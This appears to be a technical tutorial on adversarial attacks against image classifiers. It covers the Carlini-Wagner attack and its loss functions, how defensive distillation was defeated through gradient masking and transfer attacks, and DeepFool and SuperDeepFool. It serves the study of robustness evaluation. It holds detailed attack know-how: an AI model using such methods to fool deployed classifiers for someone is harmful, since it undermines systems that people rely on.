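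Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, point out that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier, because the images that keep their original label form a convex region and the attack has to find the nearest point outside it. The images that such a classifier assigns to any one wrong label also form a convex region, so an attack can avoid the difficulty by targeting each wrong label separately. Tabacof and Valle thought this would take too much computation for ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes, and picked target labels at random.

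### The search for c

If c is too small, the search stops before it reaches the boundary. If c is too large, the perturbation tends to be longer than necessary. The usual solution is bisection, which Tabacof and Valle give in full:

1. Start with a very small c and double it until the attack succeeds.
2. Try the value halfway between the highest c that failed and the lowest that succeeded.
3. Repeat until the gap between the two is negligible, and return the last successful perturbation.

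They start each run from the previous run's solution to save time. Carlini's code instead returns to the original image and resets the optimiser. It begins at c = 0.001, multiplies by ten until the first success, and then bisects, trying nine values in all. On the one-ReLU network these would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 5.5, 3.25, 4.375 and 3.8125, which close in on the threshold of 4. The code also keeps the closest adversarial example from any step at any c, so it doesn't matter that the last value fails.

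This procedure is slow because trying nine values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each takes 90,000 steps for one image and one target. Carlini and Wagner used 20 values when they compared loss functions. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, mentions fixing c as a way to speed up the attack.

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with fixed values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Below 0.1 it rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with longer perturbations. With this loss, an exact minimiser would reach the same distance for any c above the threshold, so the extra length must come from gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner argue that a large c makes the first steps greedy, moving in the direction that reduces the loss fastest regardless of distance,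 so the search ends up at a poor point on the boundary.

This is why they use the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the shortest one that the same attack found at any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. These figures show that the rule for choosing c loses little, but they don't measure how far the attack is from the true minimum.

A fixed c is also risky when comparing networks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that the best value varies, and that networks trained on adversarial examples often need a higher one. A value tuned on an ordinary network could therefore fail on an adversarially trained network and make it look more robust than it is. Any upper limit on c carries a similar risk. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another collection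 of attacks, stops the search when c exceeds a set limit. Several later attacks do not use c.

### Keeping pixels in range

L-BFGS-B enforces the box constraint itself, but most optimisers for neural networks do not. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use Adam, which scales each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradients, so they tried three ways to keep the image valid.

Projection takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel to the range 0 to 1. This can work badly with optimisers that use momentum, because their running averages do not account for the clipping.

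A second option leaves the variables free and clips them inside the objective, so the network always receives a valid image. But if a variable drifts to 1.3, the network receives 1, just as it would at 1.2, so the gradient of the loss is zero for that pixel. Gradient descent then has no signal to reduce the variable, even if a lower value would help.

The third option is a change of variables. For each pixel i, the attack optimises a new variable wᵢ and sets

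xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1, but pixels near either end of that range respond weakly to changes in w. If the pixel's value is p, a small change in w changes p by about 2p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, about 0.02 at p = 0.01, and zero for pure black or white, where w would have to be infinite. Most pixels in MNIST images are black. Carlini's code shrinks the range of pixel values very slightly to keep w finite, which leaves a factor of about 0.0000005 for a black pixel. Adam partly compensates, because it enlarges the steps of coordinates whose gradients have been small.

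With the logit-margin loss on MNIST, all three methods succeeded every time. Their average L2 distances were:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the objective is clearly the worst. Projection does as well as the change of variables, and slightly better on the harder targets, despite Carlini and Wagner's warning about momentum. They adopted the change of variables anyway. (These distances are useful only relative to each other. For random targets they are about twice the average of 1.76 that the same paper reports for its finished L2 attack on MNIST, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

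### Rounding to whole pixel values

An image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the optimiser treats it as continuous. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem, then round each value to the nearest whole number.

Rounding affects minimum-perturbation attacks more than cruder ones. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1 moves every pixel by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely affects whether it succeeds. A minimum-perturbation attack stops just across the boundary, where the slight change from rounding can undo it. Its changes can also be smaller than one level. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner report an average L2 distance of 0.32 for the easiest target. Spread evenly over the image's 268,203 coordinates, that would be about a sixth of a level each, and rounding would erase it completely. Real perturbations are uneven, so part of the change survives.

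When a rounded image is no longer adversarial, Carlini and Wagner use a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time to another whole level until the image is adversarial again. They report that this search never failed, and all their success rates are for rounded images.

### Counting changed pixels

The penalty method needs a distance with a useful gradient. L0, the number of changed pixels, has none because it stays the same under almost any small adjustment. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the L2 attack to remove pixels one by one from the set that may be changed.

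At first the attack can change any pixel. It finds an L2 adversarial example, estimates how much each pixel contributed to it, and freezes the least useful pixel at its original value. It repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful example. Each run of the L2 attack starts with a very low c and doubles it until the attack succeeds or c reaches a cap.

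The attack estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying its change δᵢ by the gradient gᵢ of the loss at that pixel. A large change to a pixel that hardly affects the loss is not worth keeping. Freezing the pixels with the smallest changes, regardless of gradient, gave L0 distances about 1.5 times as high.

The paper's formula selects the pixel with the lowest gᵢ·δᵢ to freeze. Taken literally, this is backwards, because a useful change reduces the loss and so makes the product negative. The code in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) uses absolute values, which fits the paper's explanation. It also freezes several pixels per round, up to about nine in the first round on MNIST, and starts each round from the previous solution.

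The final set of pixels, which the attack could not shrink further, may still be larger than the smallest possible set, because a frozen pixel stays frozen even if changing it would later have made two others unnecessary. Still, the procedure changed far fewer pixels than the previous standard, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which starts with no pixels and adds them greedily. For random targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner changed 16 of the 784 pixels on average, while the better of two JSMA versions changed 45.

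### Limiting the largest change

The L-infinity distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but it is nonzero only for the coordinate with the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The penalty reduces only the first change, and the loss can increase the second. After the next step the second change may be larger, in which case the penalty reduces only that one and the loss can increase the first. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent oscillates in this way and makes almost no progress.

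They replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σ max(0, δᵢ − τ).

With τ = 0.45, both pixel changes in the example exceed the threshold, so the penalty pushes both down at once. The printed formula omits the absolute value of δᵢ, presumably by oversight, since without it the penalty would not limit how much a pixel could darken. The threshold starts at 1. If a run succeeds with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. Otherwise it stops. Getting from 1 to 0.16, the average distance for random targets on MNIST, takes about 18 reductions. Because τ falls in steps of 10%, the final distance can be roughly 10% above the minimum even if every run is perfect.

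The gains over earlier attacks were smaller here than for L0. The main competitor was the iterative gradient sign method, which takes many small fast-gradient-sign steps. For random targets, its average perturbation was 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, against 0.16 and 0.013 for the new attack. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the iterative method did better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner say that their attacks found closer examples on every dataset. They also say that on ImageNet they could obtain any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level, or about 0.004. Their average is 0.004 for the easiest target, but 0.006, or about one and a half levels, for random targets.

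## Which loss function finds the smallest change, and why?

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven losses. Losses computed directly from softmax probabilities did badly in that comparison, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss, came fairly close to the best. The results therefore don't show that cross-entropy is a poor choice for attacks.

### The seven candidates

Pₜ is the probability that softmax gives the target class, and Pₒ is the highest probability it gives any other class. Zₜ is the target's logit, and Zₒ is the highest other logit. Softplus(s) is log(1 + eˢ), a smooth version of max(0, s) that approaches zero as s decreases but never reaches it.

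| Loss | Formula, with misprints corrected | Does it keep falling after the target wins? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log Pₜ, plus a constant | Yes, until Pₜ = 1 |
| Probability margin | max(0, Pₒ − Pₜ) | No |
| Soft probability margin | softplus(Pₒ − Pₜ) − log 2 | Yes, slightly |
| Half-probability | max(0, 0.5 − Pₜ) | Only until Pₜ = 0.5 |
| Log-probability | −log(2Pₜ) | Yes, until Pₜ = 1 |
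| Logit margin | max(0, Zₒ − Zₜ) | No |
| Soft logit margin | softplus(Zₒ − Zₜ) − log 2 | Yes, ever more slowly |

Carlini and Wagner can't have used two of the formulas as printed in their final paper. They print the first as 1 minus the cross-entropy of the target, so minimising it would make the target less likely. They print the fifth as −log(2Pₜ − 2), which takes the logarithm of a negative number whenever Pₜ is below 1.

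Both errors probably arose when Carlini and Wagner converted the losses in the first version of the paper to use a target class. The original losses were untargeted and used the probability Pₛ of the correct class. Minimising 1 minus the cross-entropy of the correct class does push the network away from that class, and −log(2 − 2Pₛ) is well defined. Carlini and Wagner seem to have changed the class without making the other changes this required. They evidently meant to use the cross-entropy with a positive sign in the first case and −log(2Pₜ) in the second.

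With those corrections, the two losses differ only by a constant. A constant doesn't affect the gradient, so gradient descent should follow the same path for both.

The half-probability and log-probability losses also break Carlini and Wagner's rule that f should be positive exactly when the classifier does not predict the target class. With ten classes, the target can be the predicted class with a probability of 0.3 if the other nine probabilities are all lower. Both losses are still positive there, and minimising the half-probability loss keeps raising the target's probability until it reaches 0.5.

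### What the comparison found

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 MNIST instances with each loss, combined with each of the three ways of keeping pixels in range. Every attack tried 20 values of c by bisection and ran the Adam optimiser for 10,000 iterations at each value. With the change of variables, the average L2 distances and success rates were:

| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
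|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Probability margin | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Soft probability margin | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Half-probability | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Log-probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| Logit margin | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Soft logit margin | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

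The three losses built on plain probabilities performed far worse than the logit margin. They failed on roughly half of the random targets, and even for the easiest targets their perturbations were more than twice as long. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, and for random targets its perturbations were only about 25% longer than those of the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst loss, and write that the best and worst losses differ by a factor of three.

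The average distances for those three losses are also hard to compare, because each covers only the successful attacks. On random targets, the probability margin has a lower average than the logit margin (3.22 against 3.47), but it failed on 56% of them. Its average even falls as the targets get harder, probably because only the images closest to a boundary remain among the successes. When Carlini and Wagner used projection instead of the change of variables, the same loss succeeded on 74% of random targets, and its average distance rose to 15.06.

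The description of cross-entropy as the worst loss seems to be left over from the first version of the paper. In that version's untargeted comparison, cross-entropy did have the longest average distance, 2.03 against 1.11 for the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner then replaced the experiment with a targeted one and kept the sentence. (The factor of three doesn't fit the earlier table either, where the largest ratio is about 1.8.)

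The final table also contains an unexplained gap between cross-entropy and log-probability. The two should behave identically, but their average distances for random targets are 4.35 and 3.58. The code for one of them must have done something that the corrected formula omits. If the log-probability row is the one that matches the formula, using cross-entropy increases the distance by about 3% rather than 25%.

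### What the cut-off does

An example with one dimension shows how much the logit margin gains by staying at zero once the target wins. Let d be the distance from the original image, put the boundary at d = 1, and suppose the original class leads the target by 1 − d. With two classes, cross-entropy is exactly log(1 + exp(1 − d)), so the two objectives are

d² + c·max(0, 1 − d) for the logit margin, and
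d² + c·log(1 + exp(1 − d)) for cross-entropy.

Below the boundary, at d = 1, the slope of the first objective is 2d − c. If c is at least 2, the objective decreases until d = 1. Beyond that it is just d², which increases, so the minimum is exactly at the boundary. The slope of the second objective is 2d − c/(1 + exp(d − 1)), which is zero at d = 1 only if c is 4, so only that value puts the minimum at the boundary.

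| c | Minimum with the logit margin | Minimum with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.06 |

The logit margin gives the smallest perturbation for any c from 2 upwards, whereas cross-entropy already gives one 50% too long at c = 8. This sensitivity to c is a serious problem for an attack with a fixed c. It matters less in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, where bisection would close in on c = 4 and find a perturbation very near the smallest. It is therefore unsurprising that the soft logit margin, which like cross-entropy has no cut-off, came within 2% of the logit margin on random targets.

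Untargeted cross-entropy overshoots much further. The attacker minimises the logarithm of the original class's probability, which has no lower limit, so moving further past the boundary always reduces the loss. In the same example with c = 8, the minimum is at about 3.8 instead of 1.5. Carlini and Wagner gave this explanation in the first version of their paper, and it fits the untargeted losses they were testing there. It doesn't apply to the targeted loss, which can't fall below zero.

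### A cost that no value of c removes

With more than two classes, cross-entropy can miss the nearest adversarial example even if the search over c is perfect. Suppose an image has two coordinates, a and b, and starts at (0, 0). The logits are

original class: 2 − 2a
third class: 1 − a − 2b
target: 0.

The three logits are initially 2, 1 and 0. The nearest point at which the target logit equals the other two is (1, 0), at a distance of 1, and all three logits are zero there.

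The logit margin finds this point for every c from 1 upwards. With cross-entropy, the smallest c that reaches the boundary is 2, and the minimum is then at about (1, 0.38), a distance of 1.07. Part of this perturbation is in b, which has no effect on the original class. Raising b lowers the third class's logit, and cross-entropy falls whenever any competitor's logit falls, because all of them appear in the denominator of the softmax. Raising b is unnecessary here, since the target's logit can already match the third class's at b = 0.

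The logit margin avoids this because it includes only whichever competing logit is currently highest. The 7% error in this example depends on the numbers chosen, and it would be negligible if the third class were far behind the others. Still, this kind of error is a plausible source of the small gap between log-probability and logit margin in the table.

### Why losses on probabilities fail

In the final version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to the shape of the softmax. They built adversarial examples for the first 1,000 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, then followed the straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The target class's logit rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore followed a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the original image and steep near the decision boundary.

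Extending the one-dimensional example shows why this is harmful. Suppose the original class leads by 15 at the start, and the lead shrinks steadily to zero at d = 1. The target's probability at the original image is about 0.0000003. The half-probability loss falls at a rate of about 0.000005 per unit of distance at first and 3.75 at the boundary, roughly 800,000 times as fast.

For gradient descent to reach the boundary, c times this rate must exceed 2d, the slope of the squared distance, at every point on the way. That requires a c of about 10,700, although about 0.5 would be enough close to the boundary. The logit-margin loss falls at a constant rate of 15, so a c of about 0.13 is enough throughout.

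In one dimension the oversized c does little harm, because there is only one direction to go and the cut-off still applies. In an image, which has thousands of dimensions, a c thousands of times too large makes the search greedy, so it reaches the boundary far from the nearest point. If c is too small, the attack never leaves the flat region. Carlini and Wagner report that the average c for the half-probability loss was about a million.

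They extend this explanation to cross-entropy, and there it doesn't hold. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, set out the standard derivation of the cross-entropy gradient. With respect to the logit of class i it is

Pᵢ − yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the class named in the loss and 0 for every other class. In a targeted attack the named class is the target. Its probability is close to 0 at the original image, so the gradient on its logit is close to −1, the largest it can be. The logarithm in the loss undoes the exponential in the softmax. In the example with a lead of 15, a c of about 0.27 puts the minimum exactly on the boundary, and doubling it gives an overshoot of only 7%.

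In an untargeted attack, cross-entropy is computed on the original class. That class starts with a probability close to 1, so the gradient on its logit starts close to zero. Untargeted cross-entropy also has no cut-off, and these two defects explain its poor results in the first version of the comparison.

To support their explanation, Carlini and Wagner report that the average gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, at the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. Such a small gradient at the original image fits the half-probability loss or untargeted cross-entropy, but not the targeted cross-entropy they were comparing. They may have mislabelled the loss, or this may be another sign that their first loss was not quite the one they describe.

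### Defensive distillation

The most influential demonstration of the loss function's importance came from a defence that happened to create the flat region deliberately. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before exponentiating. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

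1. Train a network in the usual way, but with a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on these probabilities instead of the labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues tested it with the saliency map attack (JSMA). They took 100 images from each dataset, targeted each of the nine wrong classes for every image, and let the attack change at most 112 values per image.

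| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation reduced accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

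The defence was thought to work by making the network less sensitive to its input. Papernot and colleagues derived the rate at which each probability changes with each pixel and found that it contains a factor of 1/T, where T is the temperature. They concluded that a high temperature reduces sensitivity, and argued that the network would stay less sensitive after the temperature returned to 1 because its weights no longer change. They presented this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

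But the derivation holds the logits fixed, whereas training at temperature T makes them about T times as large. This is because the network has to produce probabilities close to the labels after its logits are divided by T. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

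At test time the division by T disappears and the large logits remain. If the original class's logit would have exceeded the target's by 5 in an ordinary network, it now exceeds it by about 500, and the target's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and any gradient that passes through this probability is also zero. Papernot and colleagues had measured this effect on CIFAR-10. After distillation at T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They attributed the network's robustness to these small gradients.

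Multiplying all the logits by 100 has no effect on which class is highest at any input. The decision boundary stays exactly where it was, and so does the minimum distance. (A distilled network is not merely a rescaled copy of an ordinary one, since it was trained on different labels, but the rescaling on its own adds no robustness.)

### How the logit margin broke it

Carlini and Wagner first broke the distilled network by repairing the saliency map attack. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the gradients, and made two smaller changes to how the attack scores pixels. On MNIST, the repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison is not fair because they had adapted the attack to the distilled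 network.

The logit margin needs no such repair, because it never passes through the softmax. Larger logits only mean that a smaller c is enough, and the search over c takes care of that. (A later loss called DLR divides the margin by another difference between logits, so that their scale cancels out.) With this loss, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image under all three distance measures. Their average distances for random targets were:

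| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where the distances grew by 13% to 25%. On CIFAR-10 the relative increase was large, about 80% for the L2 distance and almost as much for the L-infinity distance, though the perturbations were still tiny. It is unclear how much of this increase distillation caused, since two networks trained separately can differ anyway. On MNIST, they also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between the temperature and the average L2 distance (correlation −0.05). The success rate of the saliency map attack fell steeply over the same range, as Papernot and colleagues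 had found.

The attack of Szegedy and colleagues provides a cleaner test of the loss. With cross-entropy and the L-BFGS optimiser, it never succeeded on the distilled network. When Carlini and Wagner kept L-BFGS but replaced cross-entropy with the logit margin, the attack no longer failed. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T while keeping cross-entropy also made it work.

This looks inconsistent with the formula above, by which the gradient of targeted cross-entropy should be close to −1 on a distilled network. The likely explanation is that the software computed the probability first, got zero, and then had to take the logarithm of zero. Computing cross-entropy directly from the logits avoids this problem. The failure that Carlini and Wagner saw would then have been caused by rounding, which would also explain why dividing by T was enough to fix it.

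Using logits is not enough, however. One version of the saliency map attack uses them and still fails against distillation. It adds up a pixel's effects on all the competing classes with equal weight. It therefore rejects a change that raises the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction. Distillation enlarges these irrelevant logit changes along with all the others. The logit margin excludes them because it compares the target only with its strongest competitor.

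### Did breaking distillation require a new attack?

Katzir and Elovici argue that breaking a distilled network did not require Carlini and Wagner's attack. They reduced MNIST to two digits, distilled a small convolutional network at T = 30, and attacked it with several methods. The fast gradient sign method failed when it raised the cross-entropy of the true class, but it and its iterative version succeeded when they lowered the cross-entropy of the other class. Both targeted attacks are simpler than Carlini and Wagner's.

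The experiment is a good one because, with two classes, the two attacks have the same goal. Their gradients point in the same direction, since moving away from one class means moving towards the other. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic both attacks would produce identical images. They can differ only where one of the gradients rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17, which makes the gradient on that logit exactly zero.

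Katzir and Elovici's result shows that distillation blocks untargeted attacks that use cross-entropy at ordinary precision, but they describe it too broadly, as a proof that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks. The logit margin also has an untargeted form, which Carlini and Wagner used in their first version. Katzir and Elovici overlook it when they write that the attack has none.

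They also argue that a defence that blocked targeted attacks would make the network unable to learn, because these attacks use the same gradient that trains it. But the formula Pᵢ − yᵢ gives only the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. How far an image must move to change those logits depends on the rest of the network, so the argument works against defences that hide the gradient but not against those that move the decision boundary. Some trainable networks do resist targeted attacks, such as the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues proved robust on more than 95% of test images at a radius of 0.1.

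Carlini and Wagner also divided the logits by T for the fast gradient sign method, but the attack still failed on distilled networks, which fits neither account. The first version of their paper reports that the attack's step did about 10 standard deviations better than a random step on an ordinary network, but only about 1 better on a distilled one. Vanishing gradients can't be the reason, since the division had restored them. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain it.

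This phenomenon is now called gradient masking, in which a defence removes the gradients that attacks follow without removing the adversarial examples. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that gradient masking was why the original defence failed and proposes a variant meant to avoid it. Masking works less well against attacks that depend less on the size of the gradient. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that distillation made text classifiers only slightly more robust on two datasets. Its attack used gradients to estimate each word's importance and never added them to the input. If distillation shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, the attack still identifies the same word as most important.

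### The confidence parameter

The parameter κ in Carlini and Wagner's loss offers a way to attack a network without using its gradients at all. The full loss is

f(x′) = max(Zₒ − Zₜ, −κ).

A positive κ makes the attack continue past the boundary. In the first one-dimensional example, where one unit of distance changes the lead by 1, setting κ = 2 moves the solution from d = 1 to d = 3, given a large enough c. A lead of κ makes the target at least e^κ times as probable as any other class, which is a factor of about 500 million at κ = 20.

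Such a perturbation is deliberately longer than the minimum, so its length no longer measures robustness. It is useful for transfer attacks, in which an attacker builds the example on a substitute network and then uses it against the target. The two networks' boundaries differ slightly, so the target often still correctly classifies an example that lies exactly on the substitute's boundary. A larger lead makes the example more likely to fool the target too.

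Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and varied κ from 0 to 40. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from the first network to the second rose roughly linearly until κ reached about 20, where it was close to 100%. When they replaced the second network with a distilled one, κ had to reach 40 before nearly all the examples transferred. This was a second way to break distillation, and flattening the distilled network's softmax could not prevent it. They recommend this transfer test to anyone proposing a defence, including defences that block gradients completely.

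Testing with a very large perturbation budget can also expose gradient masking. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that combines several classifiers, each trained on a different task. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity distance of 0.5 and took the falling accuracy curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust there, and the attack must have been failing for some other reason. The code contained a numerically unstable calculation, which the evaluators suspected was the cause.

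## How do attacks use the local shape of the decision boundary?

Geometric attacks estimate the position of the decision boundary from the logits and their gradients, then move straight to the estimated position. The penalty method lowers an objective until the label changes, without estimating where the boundary is, and can take tens of thousands of gradient steps per image. Geometric attacks usually need far fewer passes through the network, but an estimate made at one image can be badly wrong a short distance away.

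### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the distance formula for linear classifiers to networks that are not linear. Let s be the original label. At the current image, DeepFool computes two things for every other class k:

gₖ = Zₛ − Zₖ, the original class's lead over k, and
wₖ = gradient of Zₖ − gradient of Zₛ, the direction in which that lead shrinks fastest.

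If the logits were linear, the boundary with class k would be at an L2 distance of gₖ/‖wₖ‖. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest such distance and takes the step that would land exactly on its boundary:

r = (gₖ/‖wₖ‖²) · wₖ.

DeepFool then recomputes everything at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, where two classes tie, so DeepFool finally multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. For other distances, the dual norm replaces the L2 norm of wₖ. In L-infinity, for example, the step changes every coordinate by gₖ/‖wₖ‖₁, with the sign of the corresponding coordinate of wₖ.

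DeepFool usually needs only two or three steps. On a network-in-network classifier for CIFAR-10, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's L2 norm and took 1.1 seconds to find. The penalty attack of Szegedy and colleagues gave 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) still uses DeepFool, running it on adversarial examples that a detector has caught as one way to correct their labels.

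### Why crossing the boundary is not enough

Suppose a classifier gives one label where the score a² + 4b² − 4 is negative and another where it is positive. The boundary is an ellipse that reaches 2 from the centre along the a axis and 1 along the b axis. At (1, 0.5) the score is −2 and its gradient is (2, 4), whose squared length is 20. DeepFool's step is therefore

(2/20) · (2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4),

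which leads to (1.2, 0.9). The score there is 0.68, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops, with a perturbation of length 0.447.

The nearest boundary point is at about (1.11, 0.83), a distance of 0.350, so DeepFool's perturbation is 28% longer than necessary. Most of the excess is overshoot, since the straight line from the input to DeepFool's answer crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.353. The remaining 1% comes from a slight error in direction.

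DeepFool cannot correct either error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes it is Newton's method for solving "score = 0". Each step seeks the shortest path from the current point to the boundary, without considering the distance from the original image after the first step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the algorithm as greedy and do not claim that it finds the minimum.

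If the boundary is smooth at the endpoint and no pixel is at the limit of its range, a minimal L2 perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, which means it is parallel to the gradient of the score there. At any other angle, moving the endpoint slightly along the boundary could bring it closer to the original image. In the example, DeepFool's line meets the ellipse about 7 degrees away from perpendicular.

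On deep networks the angle can be much larger. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, which would be 1 for a perfect perturbation. On CIFAR-10 the cosine averaged 0.89 for the small LeNet, but only 0.14 for a ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a wide residual network. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so the perturbation is almost parallel to the boundary.

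### The revision of DeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues correct the direction with one extra operation. Their attack, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient w of the relevant score at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to w:

r ← ((r · w)/‖w‖²) · w.

Projecting the perturbation r onto w can only shorten it, because its length is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between r and w. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, the attack runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the projection. A final line search moves the result back to the boundary.

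In the ellipse example, w at (1.2, 0.9) is (2.4, 7.2), and the correction changes (0.2, 0.4) to (0.14, 0.42). Moving back along that direction to the boundary gives a distance of 0.3496, which matches the true minimum to four decimal places.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried alternating DeepFool steps and corrections in other proportions. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone found adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of 0.15. Adding one correction after every step reduced this to 0.13, and adding one after reaching the boundary reduced it to 0.10. Three corrections after every step did worse than one, at 0.14. The researchers suggest that repeated corrections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

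On the wide residual network, DeepFool's median distance was 0.19. A line search back to the boundary reduced it to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.09. The error in direction therefore mattered more than overshoot there, unlike in the ellipse example, where nearly all the excess was overshoot. SuperDeepFool's perturbations are still not perpendicular to the boundary. Their average cosine with the boundary's normal was 0.80 on this network and 0.72 on the ResNet-18.

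According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Carlini and Wagner's later L2 attack had a smaller average distance and a higher success rate than DeepFool in their own tests. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all three attacks. The table gives median L2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | SuperDeepFool |
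|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.26 (14) | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.09 (25) |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.29 (19) | 0.15 (91,208) | 0.10 (32) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 (23) | 0.21 (82,667) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on attacked images | 1.36 (34) | 1.17 (52,000) | 0.80 (49) |

(The 0.26 for DeepFool on the wide residual network doesn't match the 0.19 in the line-search test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

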